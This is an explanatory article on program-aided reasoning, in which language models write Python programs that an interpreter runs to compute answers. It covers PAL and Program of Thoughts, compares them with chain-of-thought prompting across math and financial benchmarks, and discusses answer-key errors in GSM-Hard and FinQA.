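# Program-Aided Reasoning in Language Models: Writing Code to Compute Answers

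## How language models solve problems in text, and what an interpreter adds

A language model is an AI system that produces text one small piece at a time. In program-aided reasoning, the model writes a program for a problem, and an interpreter runs it to produce the answer or an intermediate result. The interpreter is ordinary software outside the model that executes code, in this field almost always Python. The approach became a research line in November 2022 with two papers, *PAL* (short for Program-Aided Language models; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts* (Chen and colleagues, 2022). Each found that models solved more mathematical word problems by writing programs than by doing the sums in text.

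Language models now routinely write code to compute answers. MathArena, an evaluation platform run by a group at ETH Zurich, tests models on questions from recent mathematics papers. Since August 2026, the platform has let every model run Python while working on questions with a final answer, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026). The benefit of an interpreter is easiest to see by comparison with the older method, in which the model did everything in text.

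### Solving a problem in text

A prompt is the text that a user gives to a model, and the model's answer is a continuation of it. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a small problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and then buys 6 more. How many apples does it have? The answer is 9.

Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction, such as "Solve this problem", and the apples problem, with no examples. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved problems before the apples problem, such as a question about tennis balls with its answer, 11. These examples influence only the text that comes after them. They do not change the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024, *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*).

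A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6 and 27 a probability of 0.3 after "The answer is", greedy decoding writes 9 on every run, and sampling writes 27 about three times in ten.

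Before 2022, the solved examples in a few-shot prompt usually gave only a question and a final answer. In an illustration by Wei and colleagues, a model prompted this way answered 27 to the apple problem. When they added the working to the tennis-ball example, the model wrote out its own steps for the apples: 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. This is chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, in which the model writes its reasoning and arithmetic in ordinary text before it answers. It raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 15.6% to 46.9%. Also in 2022, Kojima and colleagues showed that CoT works zero-shot, with the line "Let's think step by step" in place of the examples.

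Wei and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the gain. When the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, it did about as well as when it gave only the answer, so extra computation alone does not explain the effect. Writing the reasoning after the answer did not help either. Writing only the equation helped on problems of one or two steps but hardly on GSM8K, where the stories are too complicated to turn into an equation in one step. The sentences therefore seem to help the model turn the story into a calculation, but only in models that were very large for 2022. Models below roughly 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical chains and lost accuracy.

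Self-consistency replaces the single greedy solution with a vote among sampled solutions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and kept the most common final answer. If five solutions to the apple problem end in 9, 27, 9, 9 and 3, the method returns 9. The idea is that correct solutions reach the same number by different routes, while incorrect ones tend to end at different numbers. With Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model, the vote raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, but it required generating 40 solutions per problem instead of one.

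Both techniques are less useful than they were. Many current models write out long working without being prompted, and telling them to do so can do harm. Dekoninck and colleagues traced poor scores for Gemini 3 Flash to the phrase "think step by step" in their prompt, which made the model stop reasoning too early, and they have since dropped the phrase everywhere. Voting depends on the samples making different mistakes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that agreement among samples was a weaker sign of a correct answer with a model's reasoning mode on than with it off. This held at two model sizes on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

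### Three jobs in one problem

Solving a word problem involves reading it, choosing the steps and calculating. In the apple problem, reading means finding the quantities (23 at the start, 20 gone, 6 added), choosing the steps means deciding to subtract and then add, and calculating means working out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model does all three by predicting text, so it produces the digits of a sum in the same way as the next word of a sentence.

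A model that usually gets each addition right can manage short sums, but it often fails on long ones because a single error spoils the total. Suppose a model gets each addition right with probability 0.9, and its errors are independent. Adding up 51 receipts takes 50 additions, and the chance that all of them are right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Even ten additions would all be right only 35% of the time. At 99% accuracy per addition, all fifty are right about 60% of the time, and the model needs about 99.8% to get the whole list right nine times in ten. Independence is a simplification, because errors probably cluster in additions with many carries, and a model that rechecks its working can fix some of them. Even so, longer calculations need more accurate steps.

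To look for this failure in practice, Gao and colleagues replaced a number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits, then compared the chains of thought that a model wrote for the original and altered questions. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the sentences were nearly identical. The model had planned the same solution and failed at the arithmetic. In the other nine, the wording changed, so large numbers may also disrupt the model's choice of steps.

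How many errors a calculator could correct depends on the problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong answers that Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model gave to ordinary GSM8K questions. They judged 46% of the reasoning chains almost correct. These included calculation slips, but also chains with one missing step or misplaced symbol. The other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence, and an interpreter cannot correct a misread question. The arithmetic in GSM8K also involves small numbers, half of them integers from 0 to 8 by a count that Gao and colleagues cite.

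### What the interpreter takes over

Program-aided reasoning leaves the reading and the choice of steps to the model and gives the calculating to the interpreter. For the apples, the model might write:

```
apples = 23
apples = apples - 20   # used for lunch
apples = apples + 6    # bought
answer = apples
```

The interpreter runs these lines and returns 9. Each solved example in Gao and colleagues' prompts pairs a question with a program and omits the final answer, because the model never has to state one. Adding the 51 receipts takes hardly more code than the apple problem, only a list and a call to Python's built-in sum function, and Python does the fiftieth addition as reliably as the first. The model still has to read the 51 numbers and copy them into the list correctly.

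Running a program gives the correct result only if the program is correct. Even then, the program has to allow for rounding where it matters, because Python by default stores decimals approximately and gives 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. Writing 32 instead of 23 in the first line is a value grounding error. The logic is right, but a variable holds the wrong value from the question, and the program returns 18. Mistakenly using a plus sign in the second line is a logic error, which makes the program return 49 even though the values are right. The interpreter runs both versions without an error message, because it stops only at code it cannot execute, such as a line with a misspelt variable name.

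Parts of this approach are older than 2022. Semantic parsing, a long-standing field, translates a sentence into a formal expression that a machine can execute, such as a question about rivers into a database query. Ling and colleagues (2017) trained a model to produce solutions as sequences of operations that compute values and write out the explanation. Cobbe and colleagues (2021), who created GSM8K, marked the calculations in their training solutions so that a calculator could fill in the results at test time. Chen and colleagues later used a calculator as a baseline for Program of Thoughts. Nye and colleagues (2021) had models write intermediate computations on a "scratchpad" before the answer, and the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) places this work just before chain-of-thought. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also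 lists among the earlier work LaMDA, which could call a calculator in the middle of a dialogue, and Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. PAL and Program of Thoughts went further by prompting a model to write the whole solution as a program, with no extra training for the task.

### The five benchmarks

Most of the evidence on program-aided reasoning comes from a few sets of problems with known answers.

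| Benchmark | Contents | Sample problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (2021) | About 8,500 school word problems, most with several steps | Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and divides them equally among 16 people. How many does each get? | 6 |
| SVAMP (2021) | 1,000 short word problems, varied from older sets | Jack has 8 pens and Mary has 5. Jack gives Mary 3 of his. How many has Jack left? | 5 |
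| AQuA (2017) | About 100,000 multiple-choice algebra questions | Trains running in opposite directions pass a standing man in 27 and 17 seconds, and pass each other in 23. What is the ratio of their speeds? | 3/2 |
| MATH (2021) | 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions | The infinite sum 1 + cos²θ + cos⁴θ + … equals 5. What is cos 2θ? | 3/5 |
| AIME (yearly) | A US high-school contest: two sets of 15 problems, each answer an integer from 0 to 999 | For which bases b above 9 does 17 in base b divide 97 in base b? Add up those bases. | 70 |

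The SVAMP question mostly tests reading, because Mary's five pens don't affect the answer. The AIME problem calls for an idea before any arithmetic, although a program could also find the answer by trying each base in turn.

Leading models have saturated most of these benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. On MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems from MATH, the five best models in the paper scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. The paper also reports contamination of MATH-500, meaning that test problems have appeared in training data, so some of the last few percentage points may reflect memorization.

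Older benchmarks stayed difficult for longer than newer ones. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K. OpenAI's o1 came close to a perfect score on MATH in December 2024. xAI's Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME when the problems were new. GPT-5.5 reached 97% on the 2026 edition, and Dekoninck and colleagues have retired the contest from their active suite. They consider it useful now mainly for testing smaller models and measuring what a new method adds.

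There are few recent results for SVAMP and AQuA, and neither is among the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied. Codex with self-consistency reached 86.8% on SVAMP in 2022. SVAMP's problems are simpler than GSM8K's, so leading models have almost certainly saturated it too. Codex with self-consistency scored only 52.0% on AQuA. Models that now solve AIME problems should do well on AQuA, but that is an inference from harder tests.

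Near-perfect scores also hide some unreliability. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found label errors (wrong entries in the answer key) throughout popular benchmarks. After they revised examples from fifteen benchmarks to remove these errors and ambiguous questions, the leading models of early 2025 still failed some elementary-school word problems.

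## PAL: writing the solution as a Python program

Gao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published PAL at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023. The method is mainly a way of writing the solved examples in the prompt.

### From the question to the printed answer

Each solved example in a PAL prompt is a question x followed by a program t that solves it, with no final answer. The prompt consists of these pairs, x₁t₁, x₂t₂ and so on, followed by a new question x, and the model then writes a program t for that question.

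In the tennis-ball problem, Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The chain-of-thought example works through the arithmetic in sentences and ends with 11. The PAL example sets `tennis_balls = 5` and `bought_balls = 2 * 3`, and ends with `answer = tennis_balls + bought_balls`. Neither 6 nor 11 appears in it. The original sentences remain as comments, which Python ignores, but each is cut off before its result.

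The comments let the model plan in words. They did not help on math problems, so Gao and colleagues dropped them there and kept only descriptive variable names. When earlier work had published chain-of-thought examples for a task, they rewrote the same examples as programs, so that a difference in accuracy would not come from a better choice of examples.

The model writes the program in one pass, with greedy decoding, and the interpreter runs it once. The output is not returned to the model, so the model cannot respond to an error message or an absurd result. Gao and colleagues point out that one could run the program in pieces and return each result to the model, but they used a single run for simplicity.

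Their opening illustration is a problem about a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and takes back 6 unsold loaves from a grocery store. How many loaves are left? With chain-of-thought prompting, the model added the sales to get 132 and then calculated 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. With PAL, it wrote a program that Gao and colleagues print in full. With shorter comments and variable names, it looks like this:

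```
# loaves at the start
baked = 200
# two rounds of sales
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
# loaves that came back
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
```

The interpreter prints 74, which is correct. The text answer of 62 was wrong because the model subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them. Its arithmetic was correct, and an interpreter given 200 − 132 − 6 would also have printed 62. PAL succeeded here because the model added the returned loaves when it wrote the program. Naming each quantity first may have made the right sign easier to choose, but a single example cannot show that.

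The same slip in a program would be a logic error, which PAL does not prevent, as the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that varies the details of GSM8K questions. When models answered in code, most of their wrong answers came from programs that ran without an error message but returned the wrong number.

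### Results on 13 tasks

The main experiments used code-davinci-002, a version of Codex. Eight of the tasks are sets of school math problems, and the other five come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier language models had done badly. The table gives accuracy in percent and PAL's lead over chain-of-thought in percentage points.

| Task | Answer only | CoT | PAL | PAL's lead |
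|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 | 6.4 |
| GSM-Hard | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 | 38.1 |
| SVAMP | 69.9 | 74.8 | 79.4 | 4.6 |
| ASDiv | 74.0 | 76.9 | 79.6 | 2.7 |
| SingleEq | 86.8 | 89.1 | 96.1 | 7.0 |
| SingleOp | 93.1 | 91.9 | 94.6 | 2.7 |
| AddSub | 90.9 | 86.0 | 92.5 | 6.5 |
| MultiArith | 44.0 | 95.9 | 99.2 | 3.3 |
| Colored Objects | 75.7 | 86.3 | 95.1 | 8.8 |
| Penguins | 71.1 | 79.2 | 93.3 | 14.1 |
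| Date | 49.9 | 64.8 | 76.2 | 11.4 |
| Repeat Copy | 81.3 | 68.8 | 90.6 | 21.8 |
| Object Counting | 37.6 | 73.0 | 96.7 | 23.7 |

On GSM8K, PAL leads chain-of-thought on the same model, Codex, by 6.4 points, or about 84 more correct answers out of 1,319. The abstract reports a gain of 15 points, but that figure compares PAL on Codex with chain-of-thought on a different model, PaLM. With chain-of-thought, Codex already scored 8.7 points higher than PaLM.

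PAL's 6.4-point lead is too large to be explained by the order of the examples. Across three random orders, the standard deviation was 1.1 points for chain-of-thought and 0.2 for PAL. The baseline is less certain, because the paper reports chain-of-thought accuracies of 63.1% and 60.1% for the same model in other experiments, which would make PAL's lead about 9 or 12 points.

Correct arithmetic accounts for only part of the gain. In earlier experiments, giving Codex an external calculator for its chain-of-thought arithmetic raised its GSM8K accuracy by 2.3 points. PAL gained almost three times as much, so writing the steps as code probably also helped the model plan them. Alternatively, the calculator may have missed calculations that the model had not written as neat equations.

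Voting narrows PAL's lead over chain-of-thought. With 40 sampled solutions per problem, PAL reached 80.4% on GSM8K and chain-of-thought 78.0%, a difference of 2.4 points. The vote probably discards many of the arithmetic errors that an interpreter would have prevented. But a single PAL program takes much less compute than 40 chain-of-thought solutions, and it brought about half the improvement that chain-of-thought got from them.

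PAL's gains are larger on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, most of which involve little arithmetic. An Object Counting question lists two potatoes, a cauliflower, three fridges and other things, and asks how many vegetables there are. The model writes out the vegetables with their quantities, and the interpreter adds them up. The model still has to decide which items are vegetables, and it evidently does this well, since PAL scores 96.7% on this task.

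The Penguins task requires keeping track of changes. One question gives a table of penguins, adds James, deletes Bernard and asks how many of the remaining penguins are under eight years old. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model mentioned the deletion but still counted Bernard, whereas PAL's program removed him from a list before counting. When asked for the day after February 28, 2017, the model using chain of thought wrote that February ends on the 28th but still answered February 29. PAL's program used Python's calendar functions instead.

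Gao and colleagues also examined where the model had low confidence in its next token on 20 Colored Objects questions, which ask about items in a row. In the text solutions, confidence was often low for numbers and for positions such as "right-most". The last item may be the fifth in one text solution and the third in another, but in code it can always be written as `objects[-1]`. This may be why PAL's accuracy stayed close to 100% as the rows grew to 26 objects, while chain-of-thought's accuracy became erratic and declined.

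Gao and colleagues chose Object Counting and Repeat Copy as problems that a human programmer could solve with a fixed program, so the gains there are weak evidence of how PAL does on questions that are hard to put into code. Repeat Copy, which asks for a phrase repeated according to instructions, has only 32 questions. PAL's lead of 21.8 points amounts to seven questions, and it beats answering without any working by three questions.

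### GSM-Hard and its answer key

Gao and colleagues built GSM-Hard from GSM8K questions by making one number in each much larger. For example, a girl who buys five bagels at $3 each might start with $15,687 instead of $23. Chain-of-thought accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1%, and PAL's fell from 72.0% to 61.2%. (The paper's running text gives 20.1% and 61.5%, a difference too small to matter.) Using large numbers in the chain-of-thought examples raised that method's accuracy by only half a point.

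PAL's own loss of 10.8 points is harder to explain, because Python adds seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits. Part of the explanation is how Gao and colleagues produced the new answers. Recalculating 1,319 answers by hand would have been too much work, so they used PAL. For the 71% of original questions that PAL had solved, they took its program, put in the larger number and ran it again. For the rest, they sampled up to 100 more programs until one gave the right answer to the original question, then made the same substitution. They worked out the last 50 answers by hand. PAL's programs therefore supplied about 96% of the answer key.

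Gao and colleagues checked 25 of these programs and found no mistakes, but the sample is small. Even if 11% of the programs were faulty, a sample of 25 would contain no faulty ones about one time in twenty.

Later work found mistakes in the answer key. In *MARIO*, Liao, Luo and colleagues (2024) examined a question in which three children have caught 780,786 Pokémon between them. The original question had 339 Pokémon, and the key still gives the original answer of 147 for one child's share, because 339 also appeared later in the program and was not replaced there. In another question, a farmer's 3,016,226 chickens and cows have 70 legs in total. The key's answer of 6,032,417 chickens would require −3,016,191 cows.

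Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning*, measured how much this matters for a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on solutions mixing text and code. It scored 70.3% on GSM8K and 54.8% on GSM-Hard. When they accepted the raw result of its calculations, before any rounding or removal of minus signs, the GSM-Hard score rose to 63.3%. They read the first 50 questions the model missed and found that the answer key was wrong for 25. They concluded that GSM-Hard is barely harder than GSM8K for such a model.

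The answer key favors PAL, though not in every respect. PAL prints whatever its program calculates, and the key contains the same kind of raw results, including 377,712.375 hours of work to pay for a pair of shoes and a belt. A model that sensibly rounds up to 377,713 is marked wrong. So is one that replies, as the model trained by Liao and colleagues did, that a farm cannot have a negative number of cows. Codex may also have made the same mistake in the program behind the key and in its test answer, in which case the mistake would count as correct. Leftover answers such as 147, however, lower PAL's score along with those of other methods.

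None of this is likely to erase PAL's lead of 38.1 points, although the size of that lead is unreliable. The change in scoring raised the score of the model that Chen and colleagues trained by 8.5 points, and even a correction twice that size would leave PAL far ahead. The comparison of 25 pairs of solutions also indicated that Codex's text solutions usually failed on GSM-Hard because it could not multiply the large numbers.

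Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) ran a more careful test in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 GSM8K questions without fractions or division and replaced the numbers with others at six scales, up to the millions, keeping every result non-negative. To sort the mistakes, they had GPT-4o translate each wrong solution into Python and ran the code. They classed a mistake as an arithmetic slip or a miscopied number if the code gave the right answer, and as a reasoning error otherwise. A manual check confirmed this sorting in 197 of 200 cases.

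Eight of the nine models made more reasoning errors when the questions contained larger numbers but were otherwise unchanged. Between the smallest and largest scales, the rate of reasoning errors rose by 14 points for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and by about 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but hardly changed for GPT-4o. An interpreter would not have fixed those errors, or the copying mistakes in 4 of 100 sampled answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In a program, a miscopied number is a value grounding error. However, Shrestha and colleagues tested solutions written in text, so their results don't show whether large numbers disrupt the planning of a program as much.

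Liao and colleagues advised against using GSM-Hard until someone corrected it, but *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) still uses it to test whether small models trained on GSM8K can handle unfamiliar problems.

### Which parts of the method matter

An ablation removes or alters one part of a method to see how much accuracy depends on it. In one ablation, Gao and colleagues removed the interpreter, so the model wrote its program as before but had to state the result itself. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, only 3.5 points above the model's accuracy when it answered with no working. They took this as evidence that the benefit comes mainly from the interpreter.

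This comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the answer in the altered examples follows directly after the last line of code, so the model has to produce the result of a whole program in one step. With chain-of-thought, which lets it write down each intermediate result, the same model scored 65.6%. Much of the drop to 23.2% may therefore reflect the missing intermediate results. Later experiments have more carefully separated writing code from running it.

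Another ablation kept the interpreter but shortened the program to a single expression, such as `return 5 + 2 + 2`. Accuracy fell 24 points to 47.8%. The interpreter was as accurate as before, so the loss must come from the model, which had to work out the entire solution without writing any steps. The named steps in a PAL program serve the same purpose as the sentences in a chain of thought.

The model also does much better when variables have descriptive names, although Python runs `money_left = money_initial - money_spent` the same way as `e = a - d`. On GSM8K, replacing the descriptive names with single letters cut accuracy from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% that chain-of-thought reached in the same experiment. Adding comments to explain the letters raised it to 69.0%. A likely reason is that the model predicts each new line from the earlier ones, and a name like `money_spent` shows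 what the value means without the model having to look back for its definition. Results on Colored Objects and Date followed the same pattern, and the ablations in *Program of Thoughts* also suggest that meaningful names help.

PAL can also be added to other prompting methods. Least-to-most prompting has the model split a question into simpler ones and answer them in order. Writing those answers as code raised accuracy from 67.2% to 72.8% on 500 GSM8K questions, about what PAL reaches without the splitting.

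### Weaker and stronger models

PAL needs a model that can write working code. Before PAL appeared, the PaLM team had tried generating Python for GSM8K and got lower accuracy than with chain-of-thought. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the GSM8K comparison with five other OpenAI models, and Liao and colleagues later listed results for newer ones.

| Model | CoT | PAL | PAL's lead | Results listed by |
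|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 19.1 | 21.7 | 2.6 | Gao and colleagues |
| code-davinci-001 | 26.0 | 31.8 | 5.8 | Gao and colleagues |
| code-davinci-002 | 60.1 | 72.0 | 11.9 | Gao and colleagues |
| text-davinci-001 | 26.5 | 8.6 | −17.9 | Gao and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | 46.9 | 65.8 | 18.9 | Gao and colleagues |
| text-davinci-003 | 65.3 | 69.8 | 4.5 | Gao and colleagues |
| CodeLlama 7B | 10.5 | 27.1 | 16.6 | Liao and colleagues |
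| CodeLlama 34B | 29.6 | 53.3 | 23.7 | Liao and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | 80.8 | 78.6 | −2.2 | Liao and colleagues |

Gao and colleagues describe PAL's relative improvement as consistent across the three code models, at 14%, 22% and 20%. The 20% figure uses a baseline of 60.1% for code-davinci-002. With the 65.6% baseline from their main results, the improvement would be about 10%.

Results from the text-davinci models show more clearly when PAL helps. The weakest, text-davinci-001, wrote such poor code that its accuracy was three times as high with chain-of-thought. Its successor, text-davinci-002, could write programs but was still unreliable at reasoning in text, and PAL beat chain-of-thought by 18.9 points. By text-davinci-003, chain-of-thought had improved so much that PAL's lead shrank to 4.5 points.

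With ChatGPT, PAL did slightly worse than chain-of-thought on GSM8K. The arithmetic in GSM8K involves mostly small numbers, which ChatGPT could already handle, so an interpreter had few errors to correct. But on the harder competition problems of MATH, PAL raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 35.5% to 38.7%.

These comparisons are hard to repeat on current models, many of which reason at length whatever the prompt. In 2022, Codex answered directly when the examples in its prompt left out the reasoning steps. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compares prompted chain-of-thought, the model's native reasoning, and direct answers, which the researchers had to force, on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard.

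## Program of Thoughts: equations, financial tables and prompts without examples

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) published nearly the same method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* within days of PAL's release. The two groups worked independently, and Chen and colleagues describe PAL as contemporary work.

With Codex, the Program of Thoughts (PoT) prompt scored 71.6% on GSM8K and the PAL prompt scored 72.0%. The two were within a point on three other benchmarks, and PoT led by about 6 points on SVAMP and ASDiv. Chen and colleagues conclude that PoT is generally better, but the choice of examples in the prompts may account for this lead. When they drew eight examples at random from a pool of 20, accuracy on GSM8K was 70%, 73% or 74%, depending on the draw. With two examples, it ranged from 55% to 62%.

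PoT goes further than PAL in handling equations, in working without examples and in passing a program's result back to the model.

### Equations with an unknown

A program like PAL's for the bakery problem computes forward, from known quantities to the answer. Many algebra questions run the other way. In one that Chen and colleagues use as an illustration, a bank deposit of $20,000 earns $1,000 more over three years with compound interest than with simple interest, and the question asks for the interest rate. A PoT program for it looks roughly like this:

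```
from sympy import Symbol, solve
rate = Symbol('rate')
simple = 20000 + 20000 * rate * 3
compound = 20000 * (1 + rate) ** 3
answer = solve(compound - simple - 1000, rate)
```

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. `Symbol` makes the rate an unknown, and `solve` finds the values at which an expression equals zero. The model only has to write down the two totals and how they are related.

To check the result by hand, call the rate x. The compound total expands to 20000 + 60000x + 60000x² + 20000x³, and subtracting the simple total, 20000 + 60000x, leaves

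60000x² + 20000x³ = 1000.

At 12.6% the left side comes to about 993, and at 12.7% to about 1,009, so the rate is about 12.6%. The equation also has two negative solutions, which make no sense here. In their AQuA prompt, Chen and colleagues declare the unknown positive in such cases, so that SymPy can discard negative values.

The paper also prints this equation on a single line, to show what a model would have to write if it skipped the intermediate steps. That line seems to be missing a zero, since it has 2000 where the simple-interest total has 20000. The equation then becomes 17000 + 60000x² + 20000x³ = 0, which has no positive solution. Its only real solution is about −309%. In a model's program, the same slip would be a value grounding error.

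Programs can also express repetition in a few lines. One example in the GSM8K prompt asks how long it takes Carlos to start making money on a lemon tree that costs $90 to plant and earns $7.50 a year after expenses. The program uses a loop to subtract each year's earnings from the cost until nothing is left. It returns 12, but Carlos only breaks even that year and first makes money in year 13. Two other example programs, as printed in the appendix, would crash because they use an undefined variable. These mistakes probably did little harm, because the model imitates the form of the examples and nobody runs them.

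### A prompt without examples

Zero-shot PoT replaces the examples with an instruction to write a Python program step by step. The model may write its reasoning in comments (text after a "#") and do the arithmetic there, so that the program only stores the result. Unlike PAL's prompts, a zero-shot prompt has no examples to show the model that comments should leave out the results.

Chen and colleagues dealt with this by making "#" less likely. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Subtracting 2 from the score of "#" divides its odds by e², or about 7.4, so a probability of 60% falls to about 17%. The model can still write a comment, but it writes code much more often. In preliminary tests, a reduction of 2 worked best.

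Zero-shot Program of Thoughts (PoT) reached 57.0% accuracy on GSM8K, against 40.5% for zero-shot chain-of-thought. Across five sets of math problems, PoT averaged 66.1% and chain-of-thought 53.7%. PoT also needs one fewer step, because running the program gives the answer, whereas zero-shot chain-of-thought needs a second prompt to extract the answer from the text.

This comparison is less reliable than the few-shot one. Chen and colleagues took the chain-of-thought figures from Kojima and colleagues, who used GPT-3, but did not name the model behind the PoT figures in their table. If it was Codex, some of the gain comes from the better model, since Codex beats GPT-3 on GSM8K by 16 points with few-shot chain-of-thought.

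### A last step in text

Sometimes a program's result is not yet the answer. In an AQuA question about two trains that set off at 11 a.m., the program returns 2.05, the number of hours until they meet, but the answer options are clock times. PoT adds this result to the question and prompts the model again, so the model can work out in text that 2.05 hours is 2 hours and 3 minutes and that the trains meet at 1:03 p.m.

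The solved examples teach the model to end with the words "keep prompting" when it needs this extra step. A few more lines of Python could have converted the hours, but the model would have had to plan for the format of the options while writing the program. Chen and colleagues used the text step only for AQuA, where the model also has to pick the option closest to the computed value.

### Financial tables

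PoT's largest gains came on questions about company reports. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (Shu, Liu and Xie, 2026) describes the three datasets that Chen and colleagues used. FinQA has 8,281 questions about the earnings reports of large US companies. ConvFinQA arranges such questions into conversations where later questions refer to earlier ones. TAT-QA has 16,552 questions about tables and the surrounding text, and some of its answers are phrases or counts.

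Chen and colleagues converted each table to text, with a vertical bar between columns and a new line for each row. Suppose a table gives revenue of $4,817.3 million for 2019 and $5,102.9 million for 2020, and the question asks for the percentage change. The model has to find the two figures, subtract, and divide by the 2019 figure. These steps are easy to work out, but dividing 285.6 by 4,817.3 to get 5.93% is hard for a model to do in text.

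The table gives accuracy in percent for Codex with few-shot prompts. "Vote" means self-consistency with 40 samples per question. TabMWP is a set of word problems, each with a small table.

| Benchmark | CoT | PoT | CoT with vote | PoT with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.1 | 71.6 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| AQuA | 45.3 | 54.1 | 52.0 | 58.6 |
| SVAMP | 76.4 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 89.1 |
| TabMWP | 65.2 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 81.8 |
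| FinQA | 40.4 | 64.5 | 44.4 | 68.1 |
| ConvFinQA | 45.6 | 64.6 | 47.9 | 67.3 |
| TAT-QA | 61.4 | 69.0 | 63.2 | 70.2 |

On FinQA, PoT beats chain-of-thought by 24.1 points, almost three times its lead on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues attribute this to chain-of-thought's mistakes in calculations with large numbers, often in the millions. The gap is this large even though they counted chain-of-thought answers within 0.1% of the correct one as right.

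Voting shrinks PoT's lead over chain-of-thought on GSM8K from 8.5 points to 2.0, but it hardly helps chain-of-thought on FinQA. A vote can recover the right answer only if several samples reach it, and few will if the model cannot divide large numbers reliably.

A later version of the paper added results for GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023. Compared with chain-of-thought, PoT raised its accuracy from 58.2% to 74.0% on FinQA and from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K. On SVAMP the gain was only 0.4 points, because chain-of-thought already reached 97.0%.

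*FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E et al., 2025) compared Program of Thoughts (PoT) with chain-of-thought on 13 models from 2024 and early 2025, sorting financial questions by the complexity of the programs that solve them. On the 238 hard problems, whose programs average ten arithmetic operators, PoT raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.6% to 83.6% and that of OpenAI's o1 from 81.1% to 89.1%. On 1,000 easy problems, GPT-4o gained only 1.3 points. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, gained 2.1 points on the hard set, and the smaller QwQ-32B-Preview lost 1.7. PoT also used fewer tokens. On the hard set, GPT-4o used 54,000 with PoT and 173,000 with chain-of-thought.

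Flaws in the financial datasets make the older scores hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues reviewed 795 test questions derived from FinQA, corrected 55 answers and clarified 58 ambiguous questions. They also specified the units and decimal places required in the answers. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy then rose from 61.8% to 85.4%, even though they had tightened the permitted error from 1% to 0.2%. Some of the Codex and GPT-4 answers marked wrong on FinQA were probably reasonable readings of vague questions.

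### Why a calculator helps so little

Chen and colleagues tested a baseline in which a calculator recomputed the equations in a chain of thought that Codex had already written. This raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 points to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for PoT. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points on both SVAMP and TabMWP and did not change on AQuA.

Chen and colleagues blame this method's rigid processing of the text. A script has to recognize a calculation before it can correct it. It can repair "23 − 20 = 4", but it may miss the same mistake in "she uses 20 of them, which leaves 4". It also has to carry each correction into every later line that uses the wrong number. In a PoT program, the interpreter computes every intermediate value, so no arithmetic in the text needs correcting. A calculator also can't solve an equation with an unknown, which may be why it didn't help on AQuA.

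"Program of Thoughts Prompting" does not test the calculator on the financial datasets, where arithmetic probably matters most. Its ablations give some indirect evidence. One version of PoT names its variables a, b and c, and the other writes the whole solution as a single equation. The interpreter runs the code in both.

| Version | GSM8K | SVAMP | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 63.1 | 76.4 | 40.4 |
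| PoT | 71.6 | 85.2 | 64.5 |
| PoT without meaningful names | 60.2 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| PoT with a single equation | 45.8 | 81.9 | 58.9 |

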